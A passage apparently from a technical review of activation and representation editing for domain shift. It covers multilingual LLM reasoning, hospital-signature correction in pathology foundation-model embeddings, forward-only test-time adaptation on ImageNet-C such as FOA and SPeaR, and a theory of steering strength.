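Kirtane and Huang designed their edit to make English examples resemble the question. If that is why it works, adding the same vector to the question should not help and might hurt, because the question is already in the other language and the edit moves it further from the examples. Yet editing only the question raised Llama's average accuracy on MGSM to 63.89%, close to the 64.78% from editing only the examples. The model may represent questions in other languages too much like English ones, so that strengthening the other language helps in both the question and the examples. The results with random vectors also suggest that some of the gain may have nothing to do with language.

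Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Multilingual Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs and LVLMs via Representation Engineering*, moved representations in the opposite direction. Their vector is the mean representation for English reasoning minus the mean for reasoning in another language, and they added it around layer 20 while the model worked on a problem. This edit alone made the model answer mostly in English, so they added a second vector a few layers later to restore the original language. Together, the edits raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy across eight languages on MGSM from 67.9% to 71.0%.

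They then reversed the first vector and used it alone, because they suspected that the early layers pulled too strongly towards English. Accuracy rose to 70.9%, almost the same gain from the opposite direction. The two edits may correct different problems at different depths, but without a random vector for comparison, it is unclear how much of either gain depends on its direction. The evidence is clearer for a related model that also processes images. On maths questions with pictures, moving its representations towards English raised accuracy from 52.0% to 57.7%, while moving them away lowered it to 48.1%.

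## Classifying tissue slides from a new hospital

Images of the same tissue can look quite different depending on which laboratory stained it and which scanner was used. Most laboratories use haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colour cell nuclei blue-purple and most other structures pink. The exact shades vary with the chemicals and the procedure, and scanners differ in focus, compression and colour processing. A classifier trained at some hospitals may therefore do worse at a new one. An obvious correction to try is subtracting each hospital's mean representation from the representations of its images.

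### Hospital signatures in frozen encoders

Many recent systems start from a pathology foundation model, an encoder trained on a very large number of unlabelled slide images. Its output for an image is a hidden representation, which pathology researchers call an embedding. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain that embeddings contain traces of the hospital because training without labels favours representations that capture whatever recurs in the images, including a laboratory's shade of pink as well as types of cell.

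They measured these traces of the medical centre in 20 frozen pathology encoders. They classified each small image of lymph-node tissue by a vote among the images with the most similar embeddings. The vote identified the centre with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00, about as well as it distinguished tumour from normal tissue (0.93 to 0.99). An encoder trained on ordinary photographs also reached 0.91 for the centre, so the traces do not depend on training with pathology images.

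Such signatures can cause errors. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined images that a similar vote had assigned to the wrong type of cancer. With one encoder, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the image, compared with 20% expected by chance. However, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours and found several fairly robust, particularly when training included a few slides with varied stains.

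There is also some evidence that the signature is roughly a translation. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, compared embeddings of matched tissue from seven scanners. In a two-dimensional projection, each scanner's points formed a similar shape in a different place. They nevertheless expect corrections to the final embeddings to remove only part of the shift.

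### Five hospitals, each held out in turn

Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, collected 5,036 H&E slides of stomach tissue from five Korean hospitals. The task was to separate malignant slides from normal ones. They trained on four hospitals and tested on the fifth, holding out each hospital in turn.

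A slide is too large to encode whole, so they cut it into patches 128 micrometres wide, typically more than 3,000 per slide. A frozen encoder called GenBio-PathFM turned each patch into a vector of 4,608 numbers. An aggregator then combined these vectors into one prediction for the slide. They tested several aggregators, including:

- max pooling, which keeps the highest value of each feature across all patches and passes the result to a linear classifier;
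- ABMIL, which takes a weighted average of the patches, with learned weights;
- ACMIL, which learns several sets of weights and hides some of the top-weighted patches during training;
- CHIME-MIL, their own design, which also combines patches into regions and links neighbouring regions.

The correction averages all the patch embeddings from a hospital h and subtracts that mean from each one:

x′ = x − μₕ

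This requires knowing which hospital a slide came from but not its diagnosis. The encoder stays frozen, but Vanchhay and colleagues trained the aggregator and classifier above it on centred features, rather than applying the edit after those models were trained.

With a single training hospital and a linear head, centring the training data changes only the head's constant, so the result is the same as subtracting the domain offset at test time. With four training hospitals, centring each hospital's data also removes the differences between their means. The classifier can then no longer use those differences to predict the diagnosis, so it may learn different weights.

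### Less hospital signal, similar diagnoses

Centring reduced the hospital signal. The accuracy of identifying a slide's hospital by a vote among its 15 nearest slides fell from 0.910 to 0.709. The linear maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between the hospitals' distributions, fell from 35.96 to 0.54.

The second drop is almost guaranteed, because the linear form of this distance compares only the means. The vote is more informative. Always naming the largest hospital would be right 52% of the time, so nearly half of the vote's advantage over that baseline remained.

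Diagnosis barely improved. For one patch size, the table gives the average of the five AUROCs within each hospital, then the change in a pooled AUROC over all 5,036 slides.

| Aggregator | Average AUROC without centring | With centring | P | Change in pooled AUROC | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIME-MIL | 0.8204 | 0.8274 | 0.10 | +0.0037 | 0.31 |
| Max pooling | 0.8429 | 0.8510 | 0.009 | +0.0042 | 0.14 |
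| ABMIL | 0.8272 | 0.8358 | 0.044 | −0.0077 | 0.048 |
| ACMIL | 0.8386 | 0.8370 | 0.70 | no gain | – |

Only the gain for max pooling remained significant after a correction for testing max pooling, ABMIL and ACMIL together. Even that gain is uncertain, because repeated runs of one CHIME-MIL configuration with the same random seed differed by about 0.007, roughly the size of the gains in the table. The P values leave out this variation because they come from resampling slides while keeping the trained models fixed. Max pooling and ABMIL also gained with larger patches, by 0.0027 and 0.0077, so a small real benefit is plausible.

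A pooled AUROC compares slides from different hospitals, so an offset between hospitals should lower it more than it lowers the average AUROC across hospitals. If these offsets were a major cause of error, the pooled AUROC should have risen most after correction, but it did not rise significantly for any aggregator. The pooled AUROC also has weaknesses, because one hospital supplies 52% of the slides and each hospital's scores come from a separately trained model.

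Brain scans show a similar pattern. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied ComBat, a standard method that adjusts the mean and spread of each site's features, to embeddings of scans from nine sites. This cut a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the site from 94.3% to 28.5%. Accuracy at diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from the same embeddings hardly changed, going from 66.7% to 65.8%. A nonlinear classifier could still identify the site 64% of the time.

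### Correcting more than the mean

If about half of the hospital signal survives centring, a stronger correction might help. Vanchhay and colleagues tried two on CHIME-MIL, CORAL and whitening. Whitening removes the correlations between features within each hospital and gives all features the same variance. They also tried subtracting each slide's own mean instead of the hospital's.

The table lists their results beside those of Lee and colleagues, who graded small images of tissue stained with antibodies for particular proteins. Lee and colleagues transferred classifiers between two image sources for each of three proteins, using two frozen encoders, UNI and Virchow2.

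| Correction | Stomach slides, AUROC | Antibody stains, macro-F1 (UNI) | Antibody stains, macro-F1 (Virchow2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8204 | 0.566 | 0.530 |
| mean | 0.8274 | 0.677 | 0.665 |
| mean and spread of each feature | – | 0.686 | 0.677 |
| CORAL | 0.8144 | 0.605 | 0.637 |
| whitening | 0.8248 | – | – |
| mean of each slide | 0.8173 | – | – |

In both studies, CORAL did worse than subtracting the mean. Lee and colleagues suggest that they had too few images to estimate the correlations reliably. They had roughly 375 to 750 target images for this step, fewer than the 1,024 or 2,560 features in each embedding. A version of CORAL designed for small samples did slightly better, which supports their explanation.

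A shortage of data is a less convincing explanation for the stomach slides, where even the smallest hospital supplied several hundred thousand patches. CORAL and whitening reduced the accuracy of the hospital vote to between 0.57 and 0.59, close to the baseline of 0.52, but diagnosis did not improve. Vanchhay and colleagues conclude that the remaining correlations identify the hospital without affecting the diagnosis. Repeated runs vary too much for the AUROCs in the table to support a firm ranking, but the results give no reason to prefer the more complicated corrections.

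Subtracting each slide's own mean removes some of the information the classifier needs when a slide is full of tumour, because the mean then reflects the tumour.

The much larger gain for antibody stains is consistent with how a linear classifier responds to a constant shift. Lee and colleagues added the same vector to all source embeddings, then trained a logistic regression on them. This changes only the model's constant terms, not its weights, as long as training does not penalise the constant terms, which it usually doesn't. The rise in macro-F1 from 0.566 to 0.677 would then come entirely from better-placed boundaries between grades, which do not affect AUROC.

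Edits before the encoder do not have this limit. Lee and colleagues also corrected the target images by adjusting the main components of small pixel patches towards their source values. Combining this with the correction for the mean and spread of each feature raised macro-F1 to 0.748 with UNI and 0.738 with Virchow2.

### How much the local offset matters

Max pooling gives an exact answer about the new hospital's own mean. Subtracting a vector from every patch before taking the maximum is the same as subtracting it afterwards:

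maxᵢ(xᵢ − μₕ) = maxᵢ(xᵢ) − μₕ

Because the classifier is linear, subtracting the new hospital's mean at test time adds the same constant, −w·μₕ, to the score of every slide from that hospital, which leaves the AUROC within the hospital unchanged. If max pooling's gain from 0.8429 to 0.8510 is real, it therefore came entirely from training on centred features.

The correction could have a larger effect with the other aggregators, because shifting the patches can change the weights they receive. Vanchhay and colleagues tested this with their full CHIME-MIL system, which averages the predictions of two models with different patch sizes. They replaced the held-out hospital's mean with the average of the four training hospitals' means, so the correction contained no information about the new hospital. AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.8374 to 0.8355.

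They present this as good news for deployment, since the system works almost as well without any data from the new hospital. It also means the local offset hardly affects how the system ranks that hospital's slides, so any benefit from centring must come mostly from its effect on training.

The offset is sizeable. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) used slides scanned on five scanners and measured how far the embeddings lay from a reference scanner's embeddings of the same tissue. Subtracting each scanner's own mean shift reduced the average distance from 18.65 to 11.33 for one encoder and from 17.55 to 13.81 for another. Subtracting a mean shift estimated from other scanners reduced it only to 15.94 and 15.84, respectively. Local data therefore help bring embeddings closer together. The paper did not test diagnosis, and the stomach results suggest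 that much of this displacement either lies outside the directions the classifier uses or moves all scores by similar amounts.

Vanchhay and colleagues estimated a new hospital's mean from 10, 50, 100 or all of its slides, without retraining. Average AUROC differed by less than 0.001 between ten slides and all of them, and they conclude that ten unlabelled slides are enough to add a hospital. But if using no slides at all lowers AUROC by only about 0.002, this experiment cannot show that ten slides are enough to estimate the mean well, because a poor estimate would have given nearly the same AUROC.

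A poor estimate of the mean could still leave the cut-off in the wrong place. At a hospital where 30% of slides are malignant, a random sample of ten has about a 30% chance of containing at most one malignant slide or at least five. Either would skew the estimated mean towards one class. With ACMIL and cut-offs chosen on slides from the training hospitals, centring barely changed AUROC but lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 73.4%.

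### Disease in the hospital mean

The share of malignant slides ranges from 29% at two of the hospitals to 49% at hospital D. Because a change in class proportions moves a hospital's mean along the class direction, the mean probably contains some disease signal as well as stain and scanner effects.

When hospital D is held out, 31% of the training slides are malignant. Subtracting D's own mean would push its slides towards the normal class by about 0.18 times the distance between the class means. With a fixed cut-off, the classifier would then miss more cancers at D. The average of the within-hospital AUROCs would hardly change, but the pooled AUROC could fall, which may be one reason it did not rise. The hospitals may also differ in their mix of small biopsies and surgical specimens, and the mean would reflect that difference too. A natural alternative would be the class-balanced mean that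 Sharma and Tapadiva computed from predicted labels for blood cells.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested a more extreme mixture of hospital and disease. They built training sets in which the diagnosis was increasingly correlated with the hospital, until each class came from a different one, and measured balanced accuracy on test sets without that correlation. Applying ComBat to the embeddings lowered the overall score in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, aggregator and data set. Across all 48, the score fell by an average of 0.63 points. Carretero and colleagues suggest that the correction sometimes removes useful information. When nearly all the cancers come from one hospital, it is hard to separate the hospital's signature from the disease using the data.

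### The errors that remain

Vanchhay and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to differences in tissue. They examined the cells in normal slides from hospitals A and C that the model had wrongly called malignant, and found that the slides resembled tumours in their supporting tissue (stroma) and overall structure, which a scanner correction would not change. Penalising the model for attending to stroma did not reliably reduce the errors.

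In a separate check, four earlier versions of CHIME-MIL, some with centring and some without, all misclassified the same 555 of hospital A's 2,636 slides. Part of this overlap could come from the fixed cut-off of 0.5 or from the design that the four versions share. But hospital A was the hardest for almost every aggregator, and none of the main models exceeded an AUROC of 0.807 there. Shifting all the scores by the same amount would not improve that figure.

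## Classifying corrupted images

ImageNet-C is the standard test of how well an image classifier handles corrupted images. It applies 15 types of artificial corruption to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which fall into 1,000 classes. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects such as fog and snow, and four digital effects such as low contrast and JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, and the experiments below use the strongest.

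The corruptions change how the images look but not their labels, and the class proportions match those of the clean images, so a domain offset computed over the whole set avoids the class-mix problem. But the classifier receives only a few images at a time and has to estimate the offset as they arrive.

### The usual remedy: minimizing entropy

Most test-time adaptation on ImageNet-C changes the model's weights. TENT, a 2021 method, adjusts the scale and shift in each normalization layer to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions on a batch of unlabelled test images.

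*Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* (Niu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) tested TENT, which adapts a model by minimizing the entropy of its predictions, on a vision transformer called ViT-Base. Without adaptation, ViT-Base classified 85.2% of clean images correctly and an average of 55.5% of corrupted ones. TENT raised the average for corrupted images to 59.6%, but its effect varied widely. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 67.4% on low-contrast images and fell from 65.7% to 2.3% on foggy ones. Entropy minimization had caused a similar collapse in the hidden-message detector. TENT also needs gradients, which increased memory use from 819 MB to 5,165 MB.

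### FOA's activation shift

Niu and colleagues introduced FOA (forward-optimization adaptation) in 2024 for devices that cannot compute gradients or change a model's weights. One of its two parts, an activation shift, edits the final-layer vector that the transformer passes to its head.

Before deployment, someone runs source images through the model and stores the mean of these vectors, μₛ. For each test batch t with mean m(t), the method then updates a running mean, finds its difference from the source mean and adds that difference to every vector z in the batch:

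μ(t) = ρ m(t) + (1 − ρ) μ(t − 1)

d(t) = μₛ − μ(t)

z′ = z + α d(t)

Niu and colleagues set ρ, the weight of the newest batch, to 0.1 and the step size α to 1. d(t) is the negative of the estimated domain offset, so a step size of 1 subtracts the whole offset. They chose this step size to make the two means equal and report no other values.

The source images need no labels. FOA performed stably on images with Gaussian noise when it had 32 or more source images. For the main experiments, Niu and colleagues used the ImageNet validation set, which contains the clean versions of the test images. The source and target samples therefore matched more closely than they would in practice, although the result with 32 images suggests that this made little difference.

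As in the two-class case, shifting the representations just before a linear head can correct a model's tendency to predict some classes too often, but it cannot make the representations more informative.

### Why the mean has to run

Suppose the images arrive one at a time and the method uses only the current batch. The batch mean is then the image's own vector, so

z′ = z + (μₛ − z) = μₛ

Every image ends up with the same representation and gets the same label. Niu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.1% in this case, which is what always predicting the same one of 1,000 classes would give. With the running mean, accuracy was 59.0%, compared with 59.2% for batches of 64. At ρ = 0.1, a running mean over single images is about as precise as an ordinary average of 19 images, so a rough estimate of the offset is enough.

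If images arrive sorted by class, a running mean with a short memory picks up the features of the most recent class, and subtracting it removes information about the label. In such a stream, the full FOA method's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 62.1%, but the experiment does not show how much of this loss came from the activation shift.

*NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) drops the source mean and subtracts the running mean of the test representations, which centres them at zero. The paper justifies this by showing theoretically that, under idealised training with balanced classes, the source representations already have a mean of zero. With 512 images of each corruption, subtracting the running mean raised ViT-Base's accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2%, about the same gain as from FOA's shift.

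Nearly half of the gain came from low-contrast images, on which accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.2%. The average gain on the other 14 corruptions was 2.0 points. A large offset does not necessarily cause many errors. For Gaussian noise, subtracting the offset raised the average cosine between the representations of a corrupted image and its clean version from −0.44 to 0.51, but accuracy rose only from 57.0% to 57.7%. The hospital slides also had a sizeable offset that had little effect on diagnosis.

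### How much the shift contributes to FOA

FOA's other part is a search for a prompt, which here means three extra vectors that enter the transformer alongside the pieces of the image. For each batch, an evolutionary algorithm proposes 28 versions of these vectors and runs the model with each. It favours versions that give low entropy and bring the mean and spread of the activations at every layer close to their source values. The search requires no gradients, but it multiplies the computation by 28.

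Niu and colleagues tested the two parts separately. The calibration error in the table measures the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | Time for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| no adaptation | 55.5% | 10.5% | 119 s |
| shift alone | 59.1% | 12.7% | 120 s |
| prompt search alone | 65.4% | 3.3% | – |
| both | 66.3% | 3.2% | 3,386 s |

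The shift alone gained 3.6 points with almost no extra computation, though it made calibration slightly worse. Adding it to the prompt search gained only 0.9 points, probably because the search already aligns the means.

Niu and colleagues reached a higher accuracy, 70.5%, when they used gradients to adjust the normalization weights towards the same objective as the prompt search, instead of keeping all the weights frozen.

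### Later forward-only methods

Several of the researchers behind FOA have since developed a faster method, *EVA-0* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026). It runs each image through two copies of the model with weights changed slightly in opposite directions. It then uses the difference between their losses to set the direction of the weight update, and averages the two outputs to get the prediction. EVA-0 reached 66.7% accuracy on ViT-Base with two passes per image, compared with 66.3% for FOA with 28 passes. On a small Nvidia computer, it processed 14 times as many images per second as FOA.

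FOA also transfers poorly to other architectures, as *ZOTTA* (2026) points out. Chen and colleagues tested it on a version of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, that normalizes groups of channels within each image. When all 15 corruptions followed one another without a reset, FOA's average accuracy was 16.8%, compared with 31.4% for the unadapted model. EVA-0 reached 45.6%, but it updates normalization weights instead of editing activations.

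Wang and Wang (2026), in *FOZO*, keep the weights frozen and update the prompt with estimated gradients instead of FOA's evolutionary search. With two passes per image and 5,000 images per corruption, they report 59.5% against FOA's 58.1%. *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticises FOA for needing up to 28 passes on every batch and for adjusting only the prompt. These objections concern the prompt search rather than the activation shift, which needs one pass.

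### Learning the edit from the test images

FOA measures its edit vector, whereas Dip and Etemad (2026), in *SPeaR*, learn theirs by gradient descent while the model is in use. They insert small modules between the stages of a frozen network. Each module multiplies channel c of the representation by one number and adds another:

z′(c) = γ(c) z(c) + β(c)

In a convolutional network, a channel is the output of one filter across the whole image, and the module applies the same γ and β at every position in a channel. The β values form an edit vector. The γ values stretch or shrink each channel, which adding a vector cannot do. A module starts with γ = 1 and β = 0, which leaves the representation unchanged. A module placed after the first block of a ResNet-50, which has 64 channels, contains 128 learnable numbers.

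SPeaR uses no source data. Its objective has three terms:

- **Gated entropy.** The entropy of each prediction, divided by its largest possible value, lies between 0 and 1. If the batch average H is below a threshold τ, the method skips the batch. Otherwise it minimizes max(0, H − τ), so the pressure stops once the predictions are confident enough.
- **Diversity.** A penalty grows as the average prediction over the batch moves away from equal probabilities for all classes.
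- **Anchor.** A penalty of λ(‖γ − 1‖² + ‖β‖²) keeps each module close to leaving its input unchanged. The coefficient λ is larger for modules near the output, where a small change affects the prediction more directly.

Dip and Etemad removed each of these terms in turn on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same corruptions to small images in ten classes. The unadapted network had an error rate of 43.1%, and the learned modules lowered it to 24.0%. The error rate was 39.2% without the entropy term and 58.7% without the diversity term, which is worse than no adaptation. Freezing the weights therefore doesn't prevent collapse if the edit is trained on the model's predictions. The diversity term helps prevent it, but assumes that the classes are about equally common in each batch, much as a domain offset assumes that their proportions have not changed.

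They do not report the scale and the shift separately. *AcTTA* (Kim, Han and Hwang, 2026) gives a rough indication of their separate effects, using a related method that adapts a network's activation functions, the nonlinear steps between its layers. Learning only a shift lowered a vision transformer's error on ImageNet-C slightly, from 62.1% to 61.6%. Learning the slopes of the functions as well lowered it to 55.3%.

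### Results on ImageNet-C

The table gives error rates in percent, so lower is better. The six methods between the first and last rows all update weights in normalization layers.

| Method | ResNet-50, batch 4 | Batch 16 | Batch 256 | ViT, batch 4 | Batch 16 | Batch 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no adaptation | 80.81 | 80.81 | 80.81 | 48.37 | 48.37 | 48.37 |
| TENT | 78.48 | 63.45 | 61.21 | – | – | – |
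| EATA | 81.06 | 62.66 | 58.16 | – | – | – |
| SAR | 81.38 | 65.87 | 60.67 | 34.70 | 33.75 | 36.66 |
| ROID | 77.89 | 59.75 | 56.16 | 39.73 | 31.99 | 36.07 |
| DeYO | 81.42 | 65.08 | 60.62 | 86.11 | 40.06 | 37.10 |
| CMF | 79.28 | 62.25 | 61.73 | – | – | – |
| SPeaR | 65.90 | 60.91 | 54.80 | 36.16 | 31.13 | 32.10 |

(The results for individual corruptions put the unadapted ResNet-50 at 81.83%, not 80.81%, a difference too small to affect the comparison.)

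SPeaR had the lowest error in four of the six columns. ROID had a lower error on ResNet-50 with batches of 16, and SAR had a lower error on the vision transformer with batches of 4. SPeaR's lead over SAR on the transformer with batches of 16 comes entirely from low-contrast images, on which SAR's error was 99.2%. On the other 14 corruptions, SAR averaged 29.1% and SPeaR 31.0%.

SPeaR's 12-point lead on ResNet-50 with batches of 4 probably comes more from normalization than from the learned modules. This ResNet-50 uses batch normalization, and the competing methods compute its means and standard deviations from the current batch alone, which gives poor estimates with only four images. SPeaR blends the batch estimates with the statistics stored from training. The transformer does not use batch statistics, and SPeaR has no lead on it at this batch size.

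The blending also explains some of the improvement over no adaptation. Kim and colleagues found that replacing the stored statistics of a ResNet-50 with those of the test batch, as in AdaBN, alone lowered its error from 82.0% to 68.1%. But the learned modules clearly contribute too, since SPeaR reduced the error of NFNet, a network without normalization layers, from 64.9% to 44.0%.

Dip and Etemad tuned SPeaR for each data set but ran the other methods with their published settings, which may not suit small batches. On CIFAR-100-C, a version with 100 classes, Kim and colleagues found that TENT's error with batches of 4 fell from 87.8% to 57.4% when they cut the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001. This was still worse than the 46.8% error without adaptation, so better tuning would have narrowed the gap without making TENT useful there.

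### Why early edits worked best

Dip and Etemad also tested the modules at several positions in a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10-C. After adaptation, they compared its representations of corrupted images with the original network's representations of clean ones. With a module near the input, the two still differed noticeably in the early layers, but the later layers reduced the difference. By the final layer, the representations matched more closely than they did with modules placed deeper.

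An early edit therefore only has to produce a representation that later layers can turn into a useful final one, even if it doesn't restore the clean representation at the layer where it acts. The entropy and diversity terms depend only on the network's output, so they do not reward restoring clean features at earlier layers.

Early edits also made the classes easier to separate. To measure this, Dip and Etemad trained a new linear classifier on the adapted representations and compared its accuracy with the original head's. With batches of 16, a single early module gave the highest accuracy and the smallest gap between the two classifiers (1.4 points, compared with 2.3 for deep placement). An early edit passes through nonlinear layers that can change which images the network represents as similar, whereas a shift just before the head does not.

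The best depth for edits still varies. In the vision transformer, using more modules across more layers helped with batches of 256, but fewer modules worked better with batches of 16. Kim and colleagues got their best results by adapting the activation functions in roughly the first quarter of a vision transformer, the first half of one convolutional network and the first three quarters of another. For accented speech, edits to the encoder's middle layers were the most reliable.

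### Learning the vector or measuring it

A learned edit can adapt to a shift that changes over time. When the 15 corruptions followed one another without a reset, SPeaR's average error on ImageNet-C was 56.9%, about the same as DeYO's 57.0%. A measured offset can also adapt if its running mean gradually gives less weight to old images. Murphy and colleagues tested such a version of NEO on random sequences of the corruptions and found it more accurate than CoTTA, a method that updates all the weights. Unlike measuring an offset, learning can improve an edit in an early layer even when the clean representation there is unknown.

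SPeaR has to compute gradients. It may adjust only 128 numbers, but if they are near the input, the gradient has to pass back through almost the whole network to reach them. By comparison, FOA's shift used 2 MB more memory than the unadapted model.

A learned edit can also remain in place after the corruption has gone. While adapting to the sequence of corruptions, SPeaR averaged 92.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, about two points below the original network. On clean CIFAR-100 images it averaged 76.2%, compared with 77.3% for the original network. Without the anchor, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about three points lower. Dip and Etemad report no such test on ImageNet. Updating weights can do much more damage. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, TENT's error on clean CIFAR-100 images rose from 26.7% after the first corruption to 48.4% after the last.

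Because SPeaR leaves the weights untouched, setting γ back to 1 and β to 0 restores the original model exactly, but someone has to notice that the corruption has ended. FOA's shift shrinks towards zero on its own when clean images return, because the running mean moves back towards μₛ.

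## How strong the edit should be

The studies in the five cases used editing strengths between 0.1 and 5, but these numbers are not on a common scale. A strength taken from one paper and applied in another setting may move the representations ten times too far or hardly at all.

### Three scales

If the coefficient multiplies a raw mean difference, a strength of 1 moves every representation by the full measured distance between the two means. If it multiplies a vector of length 1, the same strength moves every representation by one unit, which could be a large or tiny part of that distance. In Lei and colleagues' class-direction edit, the coefficient multiplies each input's own position along the direction, measured from the class-0 mean. A strength of 1 doubles that position, so different inputs move by different amounts.

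Suppose the two means are 4 units apart and an input lies 2 units from the class-0 mean, on the side of the other mean. Moving it 2 units further takes a strength of 0.5 on the raw difference, 2 on the unit vector and 1 on the projection. For other inputs, the three edits no longer agree:

| Scale | Strength | Input at 2 moves by | Input at 0.5 moves by | Input at −1 moves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
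| raw difference | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| unit vector | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| projection | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |

To convert between the first two scales, you need the length of the raw vector, which papers often omit. Sun and colleagues don't report this length for their accent vectors, so their strongest edit may have been a fraction of the measured accent shift or several times its size.

The effect of a given coefficient also depends on other design choices. Yang and Hansen restore the activation's original length after each edit, so as their coefficient grows, the result approaches a fixed vector pointing away from the accent, and doubling an already large coefficient changes almost nothing. The number of edited layers also matters, because in most language models each layer adds its output to a running total, so earlier edits persist. Adding half a vector at three successive layers, as Zhou did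 for the damaged buildings, moves the total by about one and a half vectors if the three vectors are similar.

The table gives the strengths from the five cases.

| Case | What the strength multiplies | Strength | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden messages, domain offset (Lei and colleagues) | raw mean difference | 1 | sweep from 0 to 2 |
| Hidden messages, class direction (Lei and colleagues) | position along a unit vector | 0.1 to 5.0, by hiding scheme | search on unstated data |
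| Accented speech (Sun and colleagues) | unit vector | 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 tested | apparently the test utterances |
| Other languages, shared settings (Kirtane and Huang) | raw mean difference | 0.5, 1 or 3, by data set | labelled validation questions |
| Hospital slides (Vanchhay and colleagues) | raw hospital mean | 1 | no search |
| Corrupted images, FOA (Niu and colleagues) | raw difference from a running mean | 1 | makes the means equal |

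The 3 in the language row comes from XNLI, the sentence-pair task. When Kirtane and Huang chose settings separately for each language, they also got 3 for every XNLI language. That was the largest value they tried, so the best strength may be higher. With the raw difference between the two means, a strength of 3 moves the English examples three times the distance to the other language's mean, so the edit does not work there by making the means coincide.

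### Why 1 suits a domain offset

A measured domain offset has a direction and a length, and subtracting all of it makes the two domains' mean representations equal. If the new domain shifts every representation by this same offset, full subtraction is the right correction and its strength doesn't need tuning.

The exact strength is not critical. In the one-dimensional example, the full correction raises accuracy from 80.0% to 84.1%, and subtracting either half or one and a half times the offset raises it to 83.1%. Accuracy changes little near the full correction, which helps explain why the sweep by Lei and colleagues showed no consistent gain beyond a strength of 1.

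When the estimate is noisy, the best strength is somewhat below 1. Suppose the measured offset is the true shift δ plus a random error with variance s². The multiple that leaves the smallest expected squared displacement is

α = δ² / (δ² + s²)

In the same example, δ is −0.6 and the target values have a variance of 2. With 1,000 target inputs, s² is 0.002 and the best α is 0.99, while with 10 inputs, s² is 0.2 and the best α is 0.64. A change in class proportions causes a systematic error, which more data will not remove.

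The length of the class direction measures how far apart the classes are in the source domain. Adding the raw vector at strength 1 would move the average class-0 input onto the average class-1 input. That makes sense when the goal is to make a language model write in a different tone. For a classifier in a new domain, the length doesn't measure how far the inputs have moved. Even the sign of the right correction is unknown, as the one-dimensional example showed.

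### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what happens to a language model's predictions as the strength grows. They analyse a simplified model with four main assumptions:

- The vocabulary divides into separate concepts of equal size, and each context contains words from only one of them.
- A word is more likely after a context from its own concept than after any other, and its probability depends on nothing else about the context.
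- The model gives each context a freely chosen vector h and multiplies it by a matrix W to score the possible next words.
- Training is perfect, so the predicted probabilities equal those in the data.

The steering vector is the mean of h over contexts that show the target concept minus its mean over contexts that don't. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of word z after the first group minus its average log-probability after the second. Under these assumptions, adding αv raises the score of z by αM(z), plus a constant that is the same for all words. The new probability is therefore

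p(z, α) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

As α increases, a word z gains probability as long as M(z) is higher than the average M, weighted by the words' current probabilities. That average also rises with α, because the edit moves probability towards words with higher M. For most words, the average eventually overtakes M(z) and their probability starts to fall. Only the words with the highest M gain probability throughout, while those with the lowest M lose it throughout. Words from the target concept have a positive M and all others have an M of zero or less, so the target words peak at a larger α.

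In a hypothetical vocabulary of three words, with anger as the target concept, M is 2 for "furious", 1 for "angry" and 0 for "table".

| Strength | "furious" | "angry" | "table" | Both anger words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 6.1% | 20.1% | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 59.8% | 26.8% | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 93.9% | 5.7% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

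The probability of the word "angry" peaks at an edit strength of about 2.25, while the total probability of the concept's words keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the target concept follows such a curve in general. A stronger edit therefore produces more of the concept but less variety, until the model repeats a few words.

They also studied cross-entropy, the average of minus the log-probability that the model gives to the word that actually comes next. Lower values are better. For small α, the edit raises it by approximately

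½ α² × (average variance of M)

The model already matches the data perfectly, so an edit in either direction makes it worse. The harm from a small edit therefore has no linear term in α, and doubling the strength quadruples it.

The analysis for very large strengths uses a real transformer instead of the simplified model. A transformer normalizes its final representation before scoring the words, which removes most information about its length. Once αv is much larger than the rest of the representation, only the direction of v remains, so the model makes the same predictions whatever the prompt and cross-entropy levels off.

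Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics, and typically computed each vector from 500 texts showing the concept and 500 that the model wrote from an empty prompt. The rise and fall in the probabilities of individual words appeared across models and concepts. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was U-shaped around a steering strength of zero and flat at large strengths, as predicted.

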